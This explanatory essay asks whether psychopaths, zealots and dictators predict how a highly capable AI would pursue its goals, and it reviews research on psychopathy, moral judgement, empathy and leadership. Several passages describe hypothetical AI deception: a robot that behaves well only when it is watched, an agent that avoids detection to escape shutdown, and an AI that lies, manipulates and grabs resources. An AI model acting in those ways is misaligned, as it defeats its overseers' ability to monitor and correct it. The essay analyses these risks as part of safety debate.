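# Psychopathy, fanaticism and obsession as evidence about uninhibited goal pursuit in humans and AI

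## Why look at psychopaths, zealots and dictators to predict AI?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a very capable AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly. Both sides cite psychopaths, zealots, obsessive company founders and dictators, because they seem to pursue what they want with fewer restraints than other people.

Pessimists expect an advanced AI to lie, manipulate people and grab resources whenever that would serve its goals, unless its developers find a way to prevent it. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI that would work on the same principles as the brain, defends this view in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and "sociopath" in these debates means someone indifferent to other people's welfare and approval. In Byrnes's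 dialogue, an imaginary optimist objects that practically no mind anyone has met behaves this way. Humans are the only general intelligences we know well, and most do not cheat their friends whenever they could get away with it.

Byrnes, a critic of the optimist's position, wrote both parts, so the optimist's case may be weaker than a supporter would make it. But real people hold the position, including the researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who have argued that humans are neglected evidence about how a learning mind acquires its values.

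In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes admits that the cold long-range planning he expects from AI looks bizarre next to ordinary human behaviour. But he adds that sociopaths "can be a bit more like that", as can unusually "agentic" people, who pick a goal and pursue it without waiting for permission. For a pessimist, these people show that human intelligence can work without the usual restraint. An optimist can answer that they are rare and often bad at getting what they want.

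Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that combines callousness and shallow emotion with, in most diagnosed cases, impulsive and antisocial behaviour. According to *Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay in favour of building compassion into AI, clinical psychopaths make up about 1% of the population and 15–25% of prisoners. A pessimist about AI could cite this as evidence that psychopaths are more likely to do harm, while an optimist could cite it as evidence that they are often bad at achieving their goals. Neither reading settles much, since a count of prisoners leaves out everyone who never got caught.

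The same essay discusses dictators, citing research that found higher levels of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism among autocrats than among other leaders. *David Althaus's Shortform* names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as two human failings that might survive even long and careful reflection. Fanaticism here means commitment to one cause so strong that other values, and other people's claims, no longer count against it. Althaus worries about fanatics with a powerful AI, and suspects that some would use it to make the world fit their beliefs rather than give those beliefs up. This worry is about the owners of AI, and predicting the AI's own conduct from it takes a further step.

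### Two inferences

Much of this argument rests on two inferences, which people often run together.

The *removal inference* starts from the idea that ordinary people have both goals and brakes. A brake is anything that stops a person or an AI from doing what would best serve a current goal. Psychopaths, zealots and dictators lack some of these brakes. According to the inference, their behaviour therefore shows what is left of a mind when the brakes are gone, and an AI that never had any should behave in much the same way.

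This comparison works only if the outliers differ from other people solely in what they lack, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. A reader asked Byrnes why sociopaths so often chase status if they don't care about approval. Byrnes answered that the pursuit of dominance probably comes from a separate social drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths and weak in others. If he is right, domineering psychopaths are frightening partly because of an ordinary primate drive for dominance, which an AI might not have even if it were just as uninhibited.

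The *spread inference* is that if humans differ enormously from one another, there is no single fact about what humans do, and human evidence as a whole predicts little about a machine. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* illustrated this variation with the Jains, whose religion forbids harm to any living thing, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want.) But the commenter drew a hopeful conclusion. If the same kind of brain can end up with such different values, they can't be very deeply built in, so children must learn them from their surroundings, and perhaps an AI could learn them from examples too. The variation gives more reason for optimism if people learn their values from their culture than if the differences are present from birth.

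Byrnes has another reason to distrust the sample. He says AI algorithms, which range from route-finding programs to chatbots, vary far more than humans do, so it makes little sense to ask what a randomly chosen "mind" would be like.

The two inferences also conflict. Because psychopaths are human, anyone who cites them as a preview of AI accepts that at least some human evidence carries over, and so cannot also claim that humans are a hopeless guide to AI.

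### Agents, goals and rewards

An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as sending emails, running code or steering a robot, as well as answer questions. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) describes the standard textbook approach as building agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome, given the goals people have assigned them. She points out that in this field an agent counts as "autonomous" if it selects its own actions, even if it cannot reconsider its goals.

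A goal here is an outcome that an agent's choices aim at. A delivery robot, for example, has the goal of getting the parcel to the right door, whether or not it feels anything.

Many agents acquire their goals through training. In a learning system, the reward function scores outcomes as good or bad, which shapes the system's goals. Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function too, one that scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

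The behaviour that earns a reward can differ from what the designer intended. In a thought experiment by Byrnes, someone secretly presses a reward button each time they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to value something closer to *being noticed* following the rules than the rules themselves, which would give it no reason to behave when nobody is looking. The example shows why pessimists aren't reassured that developers reward good behaviour.

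A consequentialist agent chooses actions by searching for ones that will achieve its goals. The term comes from ethics, but here it describes only how the agent chooses. A chess program, for example, will sacrifice its queen if its search finds that this leads to a win, because the queen matters only as a means of winning. Byrnes doesn't object to this in chess, but his case for ruthless AI depends on the further claim that only this kind of search can take an AI far beyond what humans already know.

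Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead get much of their ability from imitative learning. They are first trained to predict human writing, and so learn to do what a human would do in a given situation. A system that copies people may also copy their restraint, and this is a large part of the optimists' case.

### Six kinds of brake

"Restraint" covers several different things, and the human outliers do not all lack the same one.

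*Concern for others* is the brake most people think of first. A driver who is late for work slows down outside a school because she doesn't want to hurt a child. Psychologists link this concern to moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion. Nerantzi reviews research suggesting that people hold back from harm partly because of these feelings, and not only because of moral reasoning.

*Fear of punishment* would make the same driver slow down for a speed camera even if she cared nothing for children, because a fine or a driving ban would harm her own prospects. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes this the central difference between delegating a task to a person and delegating it to an AI, arguing that people use borrowed authority responsibly because their own prospects depend on it, while an AI has no such stake. That seems right for a system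 with no aims beyond its task, but less clearly so for a consequentialist agent with long-range goals, which would lose a great deal if its operators shut it down. The threat of shutdown would give such an agent a reason to behave, but an equally good reason to avoid detection.

A traveller who tips at a restaurant he will never visit again is responding to a wish for approval. Nobody he knows will find out, but he would feel bad if he left without tipping. Byrnes explains this with Approval Reward, a hypothesised signal in the human reward function that makes people want others to approve of them, and want to imagine that approval when they are alone. He thinks it explains why about 99% of people follow social norms from within, and the other 1% or so do not. That figure is a rough guess, and it depends on how sociopathy is defined. A commenter on his later essay put sociopaths at about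 10% of the population, but added that most of them aren't all that ruthless.

*Competing wants and satiation* get less attention than they deserve as limits on goal pursuit. A company founder who leaves the office for her daughter's birthday has something else she wants, and a hungry man who stops eating after the second plate has had enough, but neither is being particularly moral.

A pure consequentialist can have this brake. Suppose an agent has eight hours to divide between two projects and values the result at log(*x*) + log(*y*), where *x* and *y* are the hours it gives to each. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so going from one hour to two is worth as much as going from four to eight. The agent does best by spending four hours on each project. If the formula is instead 2*x* + *y*, returns don't diminish, and the agent spends all eight hours on the first project. Byrnes uses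 a logarithmic agent to argue, tentatively, that an AI with two desires would go on serving both. He concedes that such an agent could instead get more of one thing it wants by ceasing to want the other.

*Impulse control* keeps an angry employee from sending his boss an email he would regret by morning. Psychologists use the term disinhibition for weak impulse control combined with poor regard for later consequences. A person can be disinhibited without being callous, and vice versa. Impulse control is unusual on this list because it mostly protects a person's *own* longer-term goals. People who lose it usually become worse at planning, whereas a loss of concern for others may make someone's plans more dangerous.

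The last kind, *external brakes*, comes from other people or institutions, and includes law, rivals and the risk of being deposed. For example, a manager wants to pay himself a bonus out of the company account, but the bank requires a second signature. Unlike fear of punishment, this kind of brake works on a man who is afraid of nothing. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to hand tasks over to other people, but still do not constrain AI agents.

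People disagree about how much external restraints could do alone. Byrnes thinks institutions hold up because almost everybody in them wants to follow the rules and punish those who don't, so honest police officers and judges can deal with the few who are corrupt. Commenting on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader suggested that if most people really were ruthless, this would be good news, because it would mean that laws and norms restrain ruthless minds remarkably well. Another replied that the law barely restrains human sociopaths, even though they are not very good at evading it, and would do little against an AI that was good at evading it.

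Later sections identify which of these six is missing in psychopaths, in people with certain brain injuries, in zealots, founders and dictators, and in AI systems.

### How the comparison developed

Philosophers were calling machines psychopathic before today's AI existed. In *Moral appearances*, Coeckelbergh (2010) considered robots that follow moral rules but have no emotions, and noted the worry that such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous because they would not be full moral agents. In response, he suggested that future robots might learn to create the appearance of emotion. That offers little reassurance, because psychopaths can also be charming.

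In December 2012 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, posted a long set of notes on psychopathy to LessWrong, a web forum where many of the early arguments about AI risk took place. He collected excerpts from the clinical literature on whether psychopaths respond to treatment, how well they do in life and why evolution might have produced them. He wanted to know whether one could dismiss psychopaths as "broken" and therefore irrelevant to AI. If they turned out to be healthy people with a normal upbringing who could gain wealth and power and were still amoral, then decency would look fragile even in human minds, and there would be less reason to expect it in an artificial one by default. Gwern stated this early form of the removal inference as a conditional, so it depends on the evidence about actual psychopaths.

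The press made the comparison less carefully. Nerantzi lists headlines from 2018 to 2023, including "All AIs are psychopaths" and one that introduced a program named Norman as the world's first psychopathic AI. She asks what the comparison could sensibly mean, and finds that psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions and can both reason well about how to reach a goal. But they lack moral emotions for different reasons. Psychopaths are conscious people who could in principle feel guilt but don't, while there is no good evidence that AI systems feel anything.

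She also narrows the comparison to "successful" or subclinical psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not erratic or impulsive. The narrower analogy is tidier, but it excludes by definition the traits that make many diagnosed psychopaths poor at pursuing goals, so we cannot learn from it whether callousness and good planning tend to go together in real people.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on AI risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that AI models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they train on. If so, the variety of human character matters directly for predicting AI, because zealots and tyrants also left plenty of writing.

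Others doubt that an AI has to resemble a decent human to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that alien motives would be harder to predict in unfamiliar situations, but cites how well existing systems already extend their good behaviour to new situations as some reassurance. One reader who replied to Byrnes in 2025 thought the human comparison was oversold because evolution shaped people for some peculiar reasons. He thought the history of engineering complex systems to be predictable was a much better guide.

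## What does a psychopath lack, and what does a psychopath keep?

The removal inference treats psychopaths as ordinary people who lack something, and psychologists have argued since the 1940s about what they lack. On several tests, psychopaths do badly at first but much better once somebody tells them what to attend to or makes them slow down. This suggests that the popular answer, that they lack a conscience or fear, is too simple.

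### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The modern picture of psychopathy comes largely from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Johnson (1989), in *Partial Helplessness Conditioning as a Possible Etiological Factor in Psychopathy*, lists the 16 features Cleckley described. His psychopaths are charming, logical and remarkably poised. They feel no remorse, love nobody and have little idea how their behaviour strikes other people. They also follow no life plan, drift from thrill to thrill and often break the law for no obvious gain, which makes them a strange model for a mind that pursues one goal relentlessly.

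The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare later developed the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* describes as the most widely used diagnostic tool. An assessor interviews the person at length, reads their criminal and medical records, and scores 20 items, such as impulsivity or lack of remorse, from 0 to 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Hare diagnoses psychopathy at 30 or more, the usual cutoff in North America, but some European researchers use a lower one. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) used 26 for its Dutch offenders.

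Most of the items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers personality and emotion, including shallow feeling, glib charm and a lack of guilt. Factor 2 covers an impulsive, unstable way of life, including childhood behaviour problems and living off other people.

Someone can score zero on five of the checklist's 20 items and still reach 30 by scoring 2 on the other fifteen, so two people with the same diagnosis may share only ten traits. Factor 1 has eight items, worth at most 16 points, so an utterly callous person with steady habits and a clean record would score far below 30. The people classed as psychopaths in most of these experiments are therefore callous and also have a history of impulsive or antisocial behaviour.

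Christopher Patrick and colleagues proposed a different scheme in 2009, the triarchic model, which splits psychopathy into three traits that anyone can have more or less of. Boldness is a mixture of fearlessness, calm under stress and social assertiveness. Meanness is a readiness to exploit and hurt people. Disinhibition is the weak impulse control described earlier. Each trait involves a different weak brake: fear of punishment in boldness, concern for others in meanness, and impulse control in disinhibition. The model doesn't require the three traits to occur together.

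Psychologists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam pooled studies of a questionnaire that measures a very similar trait, fearless dominance, and doubted that it had much to do with psychopathy. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues defended its relevance in their reply, *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*. The doubts are understandable, because a calm, confident surgeon who is kind to her patients has no disorder. But without boldness, psychopathy lacks the poise that so struck Cleckley and starts to look like persistent criminality combined with cruelty.

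Psychiatry has no official ruling that settles this. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* notes that the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, does not list psychopathy as a separate disorder, despite a long debate about adding it.

### Playing on while losing

In one of the best-known experiments on psychopaths, *Response perseveration in psychopaths* (Newman, Patterson and Kosson, 1987), prisoners played a card game for money, choosing each time whether to turn over another card or stop. Most cards won at first, but losing cards became more and more common, so it made sense to quit partway through. Psychopathic prisoners played longer than the others and ended up with less money.

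The difference disappeared when the experimenters made the players deliberate for five seconds before each response, according to *Risky Decisions and Their Consequences*, a later study of antisocial boys with drug problems. Five seconds is not long enough for someone to start caring about money, so the psychopaths presumably cared about it all along but didn't take their losses into account while they were trying to win.

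Other experiments use a simpler test called passive avoidance, which means learning not to do something that brings a penalty. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, Newman and Kosson (1986) tested 60 white male prisoners on a task where they had to respond to some signals and ignore others. In one version they could win or lose money, and in the other they could only lose it. Psychopaths more often responded when they should have done nothing. Johnson, reviewing this research, reported that psychopaths might find it especially hard to hold back from something that had been rewarded before.

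In 2004 James Blair and colleagues ran a version that separated winning from losing more cleanly. Eight numbers appeared on a screen, ten times each. Pressing the space bar won points for four of them and lost points for the other four, in amounts from 1 to 2,000. Psychopaths learned to press for the winning numbers as well as non-psychopaths did. However, they pressed more often for the losing numbers, and large penalties deterred them no more than small ones. So they keep a normal appetite for reward but have trouble learning from punishment.

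Not every study has found these results. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* compared just over 40 people with high or low psychopathic tendencies and found no significant difference in their learning errors. Psychopathy also seems only weakly related to poor impulse control in the narrow sense. Across 17 studies with 1,394 participants, its correlation with the ability to hold back a response that had become automatic was only −0.14.

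Taking longer to decide does not always help, either. In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, violent men did a betting task that showed them the odds. Like other people, they took longer to decide as the odds got worse, so they evidently understood the risk. They still made worse decisions than non-offenders and tended to adjust their bets less. This was true of offenders with and without psychopathy, so some of what looks like a psychopathic deficit may be common to violent criminals in general.

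### Knowing right from wrong

Losing at cards hurts only the player. For predictions about dangerous AI, it matters more whether psychopaths understand that they shouldn't hurt other people.

Blair tested this in 1995 using the difference between moral and conventional rules. Eating in class becomes acceptable if the teacher allows it, but cruelty does not. In an example from IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, students would balk if their lecturer told them they could torture each other as a class exercise. Most children can tell the two kinds of rule apart by about age three. Blair found that psychopaths could not do so reliably.

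According to Cima and colleagues, adult psychopaths tend to fail by judging that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is just as forbidden as hitting the waiter. This mistake is odd because they are too strict about pyjamas rather than too relaxed about violence. Prisoners may condemn everything because they want to look reformed. Cima and colleagues add that the researchers had used stories written for children, and that young psychopaths made the opposite mistake, calling most things permissible. A single emotional deficit would not easily explain why adults and teenagers err in opposite directions.

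Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to call every misdeed immoral. They asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of misdeeds into moral wrongs and acts that broke only a convention, and told them that half the list belonged in each group. A prisoner who called everything immoral would get half the list wrong. The total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately the prisoners sorted the list. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

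The philosopher Neil Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, was not convinced. He points out that knowing the answers split evenly makes the task easier, and that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' responses. An intelligent person could answer many of the questions correctly by noticing how other people talk about different misdeeds, even without sensing the difference personally. Although the total score on the checklist made no difference, people who scored high on its emotional part did worse. Blair's theory predicts this result, which also shows that a total score can hide the effect of one component.

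Cima and colleagues used harder cases, giving 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. Some dilemmas were impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and others were personal, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. People normally find the personal kind much harder to accept, and researchers often attribute this to emotion. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in both other groups but not in the psychopaths. If moral judgement depended on normal emotion, the psychopaths should have answered the dilemmas differently from the other groups.

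All three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, and the statistical test detected no difference between the groups (p = 0.81). The paper's title concludes that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The experiment did not measure caring. Cima and colleagues inferred indifference from how psychopaths behave, but the comparison group had also committed serious crimes, including murder in 35% of cases, compared with 29% for the psychopaths. The question after each dilemma was "Would you X?", which is about what someone would do rather than what is right, so a man who knew the right answer but didn't care about it might be expected to say yes more often. On average, the psychopaths were more permissive on 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas in which harming one person would help others, but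 the answers varied too much for the difference to be reliable.

Other research does find a gap between judging and acting. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes studies that ask separately what is right and what the person would choose. These suggest that psychopathic people may recognise a moral matter without acting on it. But their moral knowledge may not be fully intact. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some people whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. Both people's own standards and their grasp of society's standards seemed to play a role in the link with psychopathy. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) called a decade of findings on the subject inconsistent.

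On balance, many psychopaths seem to know that what they do is wrong in easy cases. They know the rules well enough to say what other people would condemn, and that knowledge is most of what a person needs to manipulate others.

### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in the brain. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched short films of one hand caressing another, hurting it, pushing it away or touching it neutrally. According to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, the researchers first asked everybody to watch as they would a favourite film, and later to try to feel what the people on the screen felt. They also had the participants touched in similar ways, to find out which parts of the brain respond to a person's own sensations.

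When healthy people watch someone else's hand get hurt, some of the brain regions that process their own pain become active. Meffert and colleagues found much less of this activity in psychopathic participants when they watched actors' hands get hurt without special instructions. When participants were told to feel with the actors, most of the difference between the groups disappeared. The researchers concluded that psychopaths can share other people's sensations but tend not to do so spontaneously.

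This result is about brain activity, so *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative. Brain differences don't always come with differences in what people can do. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 imprisoned psychopaths showed no overall deficit on tests of reading faces and emotions, even though their brain activity differed from that of 18 healthy people.

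Instructions don't always help, either. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) asked prisoners to imagine another person in pain. The higher their Factor 1 scores, the weaker the response in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in fear and in feeling one's own body. Among the most psychopathic prisoners, Factor 1 scores also predicted the response in the ventral striatum, which is active when people get rewards. This doesn't show that they enjoyed the thought, because the region also responds to many other things. But the study makes it harder to believe that psychopaths have a fully normal capacity for empathy and only need to be asked to use it.

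Drayton and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem of interpreting scans by measuring how fast people answer. They showed 106 male prisoners a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a figure standing in it. In one task, each prisoner reported how many dots he himself could see. Most people slow down if the figure can see a different number, because they take in its point of view without meaning to. The higher a prisoner's psychopathy score, the less the figure's view slowed him down. When prisoners had to report how many dots the figure could see, their own view interfered to the usual extent, whatever their score.

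This kind of mind would be convenient in everyday life. Most of us are affected by other people's feelings whether we like it or not, but a psychopath might consider them only when it's useful to him, such as when he wants to sell someone a bad car.

### Which brake is missing?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these findings, and each of them identifies a different brake.

The oldest hypothesis is that psychopaths feel little fear. In the 1950s David Lykken found that psychopaths sweated less at a signal they had learned to associate with an electric shock, and were worse at avoiding responses that he punished. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) credits his study with starting this hypothesis and lists many later studies in which psychopathic offenders reacted less while waiting for a shock. If the hypothesis is right, psychopaths lack the fear of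 punishment, so they would know about the speed camera but not be bothered by it.

Low fear explains why psychopaths learn poorly from punishment, and could explain the poise Cleckley described. It doesn't easily explain the effect of the five-second pause, because waiting doesn't make anyone more easily frightened. Nor does it easily explain evidence cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?* that psychopaths do show a fear response when they focus on the threat itself.

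Blair explains psychopathy by a weak response to other people's distress. Most people find the sight of someone crying or frightened unpleasant enough to interrupt an attack. Blair thinks this is also how children learn that hitting is worse than talking in class, since hitting makes somebody cry. A child who isn't upset by tears would learn both rules as arbitrary prohibitions. On this account, psychopaths lack the concern for others that would otherwise restrain them, which fits the popular idea of a psychopath better than the other explanations do. But it can't explain the card game, where nobody else gets hurt, and it depends heavily on the test of moral and conventional rules that Aharoni and colleagues questioned.

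The third explanation is narrow attention. Newman, Hiatt and MacCoon, in *Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience in Disinhibitory Psychopathology*, argue that self-control depends on noticing things outside your current goal. Attention goes first to the dominant goal, and any remaining capacity goes to everything else. Normally a worrying signal is strong enough to pull attention away from the goal, so the person can reconsider. Self-control fails when this shift doesn't happen. Their example is a burglar who breaks in despite the surveillance cameras.

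On this view, a psychopath doesn't lack any particular inhibition. He could have fear and some concern for others, but neither would restrain him while he was focused on something he wanted. This explains why a pause or an instruction makes such a difference, and why the trouble appears in tasks with money and dots as well as in those with shocks and crying faces.

The effect is modest. In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) pooled the studies that tested the hypothesis and found an average correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and this kind of failure, or about 4% of the variation between people. Supporters of the hypothesis have disputed their analysis. A more basic problem is that psychopaths also do harm slowly. A man who spends six months befriending a widow in order to steal her savings has far more time to reflect than a five-second pause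 allows. Narrow attention might explain why he never spontaneously felt sorry for her, but he must have thought about her feelings almost every day and still went ahead.

Attention and callousness probably both matter, to different degrees in different people. That would explain both the widow and the card game, and it fits a checklist that mixes the two.

None of the three is much evidence about the wish for approval, the restraint that Byrnes considers most important. Cleckley thought that praise and blame affected psychopaths only briefly, if at all. But most of these experiments used money, shocks and pictures of strangers, and did not test whether the participants wanted anyone to think well of them. If Byrnes's Approval Reward exists and psychopaths lack it, the standard laboratory tests could easily have missed its absence.

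Which explanation is right matters for the removal inference. If psychopaths lack concern or fear, they are roughly comparable to a machine that never had either. If they have both but fail to use them in the middle of a task, they are closer to ordinary people who are badly distracted, and they tell us less about a mind that has neither.

### One condition or several?

Most participants in these experiments were men in prisons or secure hospitals, because that is where psychologists can find enough people with high psychopathy scores. Cleckley believed that many psychopaths were clever enough to stay out of prison. If he was right, the experiments have largely missed them.

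The groups studied are often tiny. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* includes a study of how people respond to unfair offers that had six "primary" psychopaths, roughly the cold type, and six "secondary" psychopaths, roughly the anxious and impulsive type. Another study in the review had 18 psychopaths. In groups this small, one or two unusual men can create or hide an effect.

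Small samples are just as much of a problem for studies that find psychopaths to be normal. Cima and colleagues compared 14 psychopaths with 35 other people. If the true difference in moral judgement were about 0.4 standard deviations, equivalent to the average attention effect in Smith and Lilienfeld, an ordinary statistical test on groups of that size would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting it. Their result rules out a very large difference in moral judgement, but not a moderate one.

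Cima and colleagues report an average checklist score of 27.1 for the psychopaths, with a standard deviation of 8.6. If everyone had scored at least 26, the study's cut-off, the standard deviation could not have been above about 4. Either one of the figures is wrong or some of the men scored below the cut-off, which was already lower than Hare's.

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen goes further. He argues that decades of studies have failed to confirm the common view of psychopaths as a distinct kind of person with no empathy or conscience, and that researchers should have given up the idea instead of repeatedly adjusting the theory to save it. He also argues that the diagnosis does more harm than good, partly because courts and prisons use it to make decisions about people's lives.

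Larsen's critique is strongest against the claim that psychopaths are a separate type with one defining defect. The experiments on moral knowledge and empathy don't support that claim, and given how the checklist is scored, it would be surprising if they did. The critique is less convincing as a reason to ignore the individual traits. Some people are much more callous than others, and some of them are also impulsive, whether or not the combination deserves a name. But if the traits matter individually, "psychopath" is a poor category to compare with an AI. A prediction that rests on callousness needs evidence about callous people, including those with good self-control, whom the checklist wasn't designed to find.

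## Does psychopathy make people better at getting what they want?

People often picture psychopaths as both ruthless and effective. This is intuitive because someone with fewer inhibitions should achieve more of his goals. A salesman who is willing to lie can do everything an honest salesman can, and can also lie when that would close the deal.

A ruthless person can choose from a larger set of actions, and the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller set it contains. But this only helps someone who picks his best option, and an impulsive person often doesn't. The comparison also holds only if other people keep treating him the same way. If customers hear about a salesman's lies and stop returning his calls, he loses deals that an honest rival could still make.

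### Prison, school and pay

Many psychopaths end up in prison, which is evidence against the popular view that psychopathy helps people get what they want. However, this evidence is partly circular, because Hare's checklist gives points for juvenile delinquency, a varied criminal record and breaking the conditions of release. It also gives points for irresponsibility and lacking realistic long-term goals, so an unstable working life is almost part of the diagnosis.

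Research on reoffending gives a better idea of which traits are harmful. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of research on personality and crime, reports that the unstable lifestyle and antisocial history are the most consistent predictors of reoffending among young offenders. It also cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which impulsivity was more strongly linked to juvenile delinquency than callousness was.

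Surveys of ordinary people avoid much of the circularity. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, 3,387 people filled in a questionnaire that measures boldness, self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness separately. These were the correlations with how they were doing in life:

| Trait | Income | Education | Leadership positions held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
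| Self-centred impulsivity | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.09 |
| Coldheartedness | −0.01 | −0.14 | 0.05 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common. That share is only about 8% for impulsivity and education, the largest correlation here, and less than 0.5% for boldness and income.

The three traits also overlap, since coldhearted people tend to be impulsive as well. From the published correlations, we can calculate how each trait relates to income among people who are alike on the other two. One standard deviation more boldness goes with about 0.19 standard deviations more income, and the same increase in impulsivity goes with about 0.26 less. Coldheartedness has almost no association with income (0.02). A survey can't show what causes what, and a promotion might make someone bolder. But if not caring about people were a big advantage in earning money, it ought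 to be visible here.

### Fund managers and executives

Hedge fund managers with psychopathic tendencies earned lower returns in one study, even though ruthlessness might be expected to help in a ruthless profession. Hedge funds invest large sums for pension funds and other wealthy clients. *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017), by Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner, compared signs of psychopathy in the nonverbal behaviour of 101 managers during interviews with ten years of financial results. Fortune (2017) reported an average return of 7.27%, with managers high in psychopathy earning 0.88 percentage points less. If these are yearly rates, $1 million would grow in ten years to about $2.02 million with an average manager and $1.86 million with one high in psychopathy.

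High returns are the clients' goal, though. A fund manager can get rich on mediocre results if he persuades enough people to hand over their money and leave it with him. Ten Brinke told Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, that more psychopathic people tend to "talk the talk, but not walk the walk". Her earlier study of US senators is more relevant to personal goals. According to a press release from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, senators who behaved in ways associated with psychopathy were less likely to win co-sponsors for their bills, which a senator presumably wants to do.

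*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) is the best-known study of psychopaths in business. Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies, used Hare's checklist to score 203 managers and professionals whom the companies had picked for management training. About 80% scored between 0 and 3 out of 40, but eight people, or 3.9%, reached the usual cutoff of 30 for psychopathy. When the scores were converted to a shorter version of the checklist, about 3% of the corporate group fell in the psychopathic range, against 0.2% of a community sample, though such percentages depend on a handful of people.

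Seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more held management posts, two of them as vice-presidents. Across the whole sample, though, the score was unrelated to rank (correlation 0.02) and to whether the company considered someone a future leader. The Psychologist, a British magazine, wrongly reported that the study found high scorers tended to hold higher positions.

Colleagues rated the high scorers as good communicators (a correlation of 0.33) and good strategic thinkers (0.30), but as poor managers (−0.49) and poor team players (−0.71). Their bosses also gave them worse appraisals (−0.41). The correlation of −0.71 is unusually large for this kind of research and may be inflated. Babiak based his psychopathy scores partly on meetings with each person's bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and the ratings came from people in the same roles. If they disliked a manager, that could have both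 raised the manager's psychopathy score and lowered their ratings.

Still, bad appraisals did not seem to harm the high scorers much. During the study the companies dismissed two people for poor performance, neither of whom had a high score. They put two high scorers on probation, and both started legal action against their employers. If the high scorers wanted a senior job and a senior salary, they were doing about as well as anyone else in the sample, though their employers were getting less in return.

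### Becoming a leader and being a good one

Babiak's results suggest that psychopathy might help people get a job without helping them do it. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) tested this in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* by pooling 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership. In a summary for general readers, Landay and Harms say that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Both links were weak. By a common convention, a "small" correlation is about 0.1, which means that the trait accounts for around 1% of the variation. Credé told his employer, Iowa State University (2018), that there was no evidence that executive suites are full of psychopaths.

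These averages combine different results for men and women. Medical Brief, citing the paper's abstract, reports that men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective as leaders. Women with these tendencies were less effective as leaders and about as likely as other women to become leaders. The simplest explanation is that people forgive men for behaviour that they hold against women. If so, part of the trait's apparent effect depends on how others respond to it.

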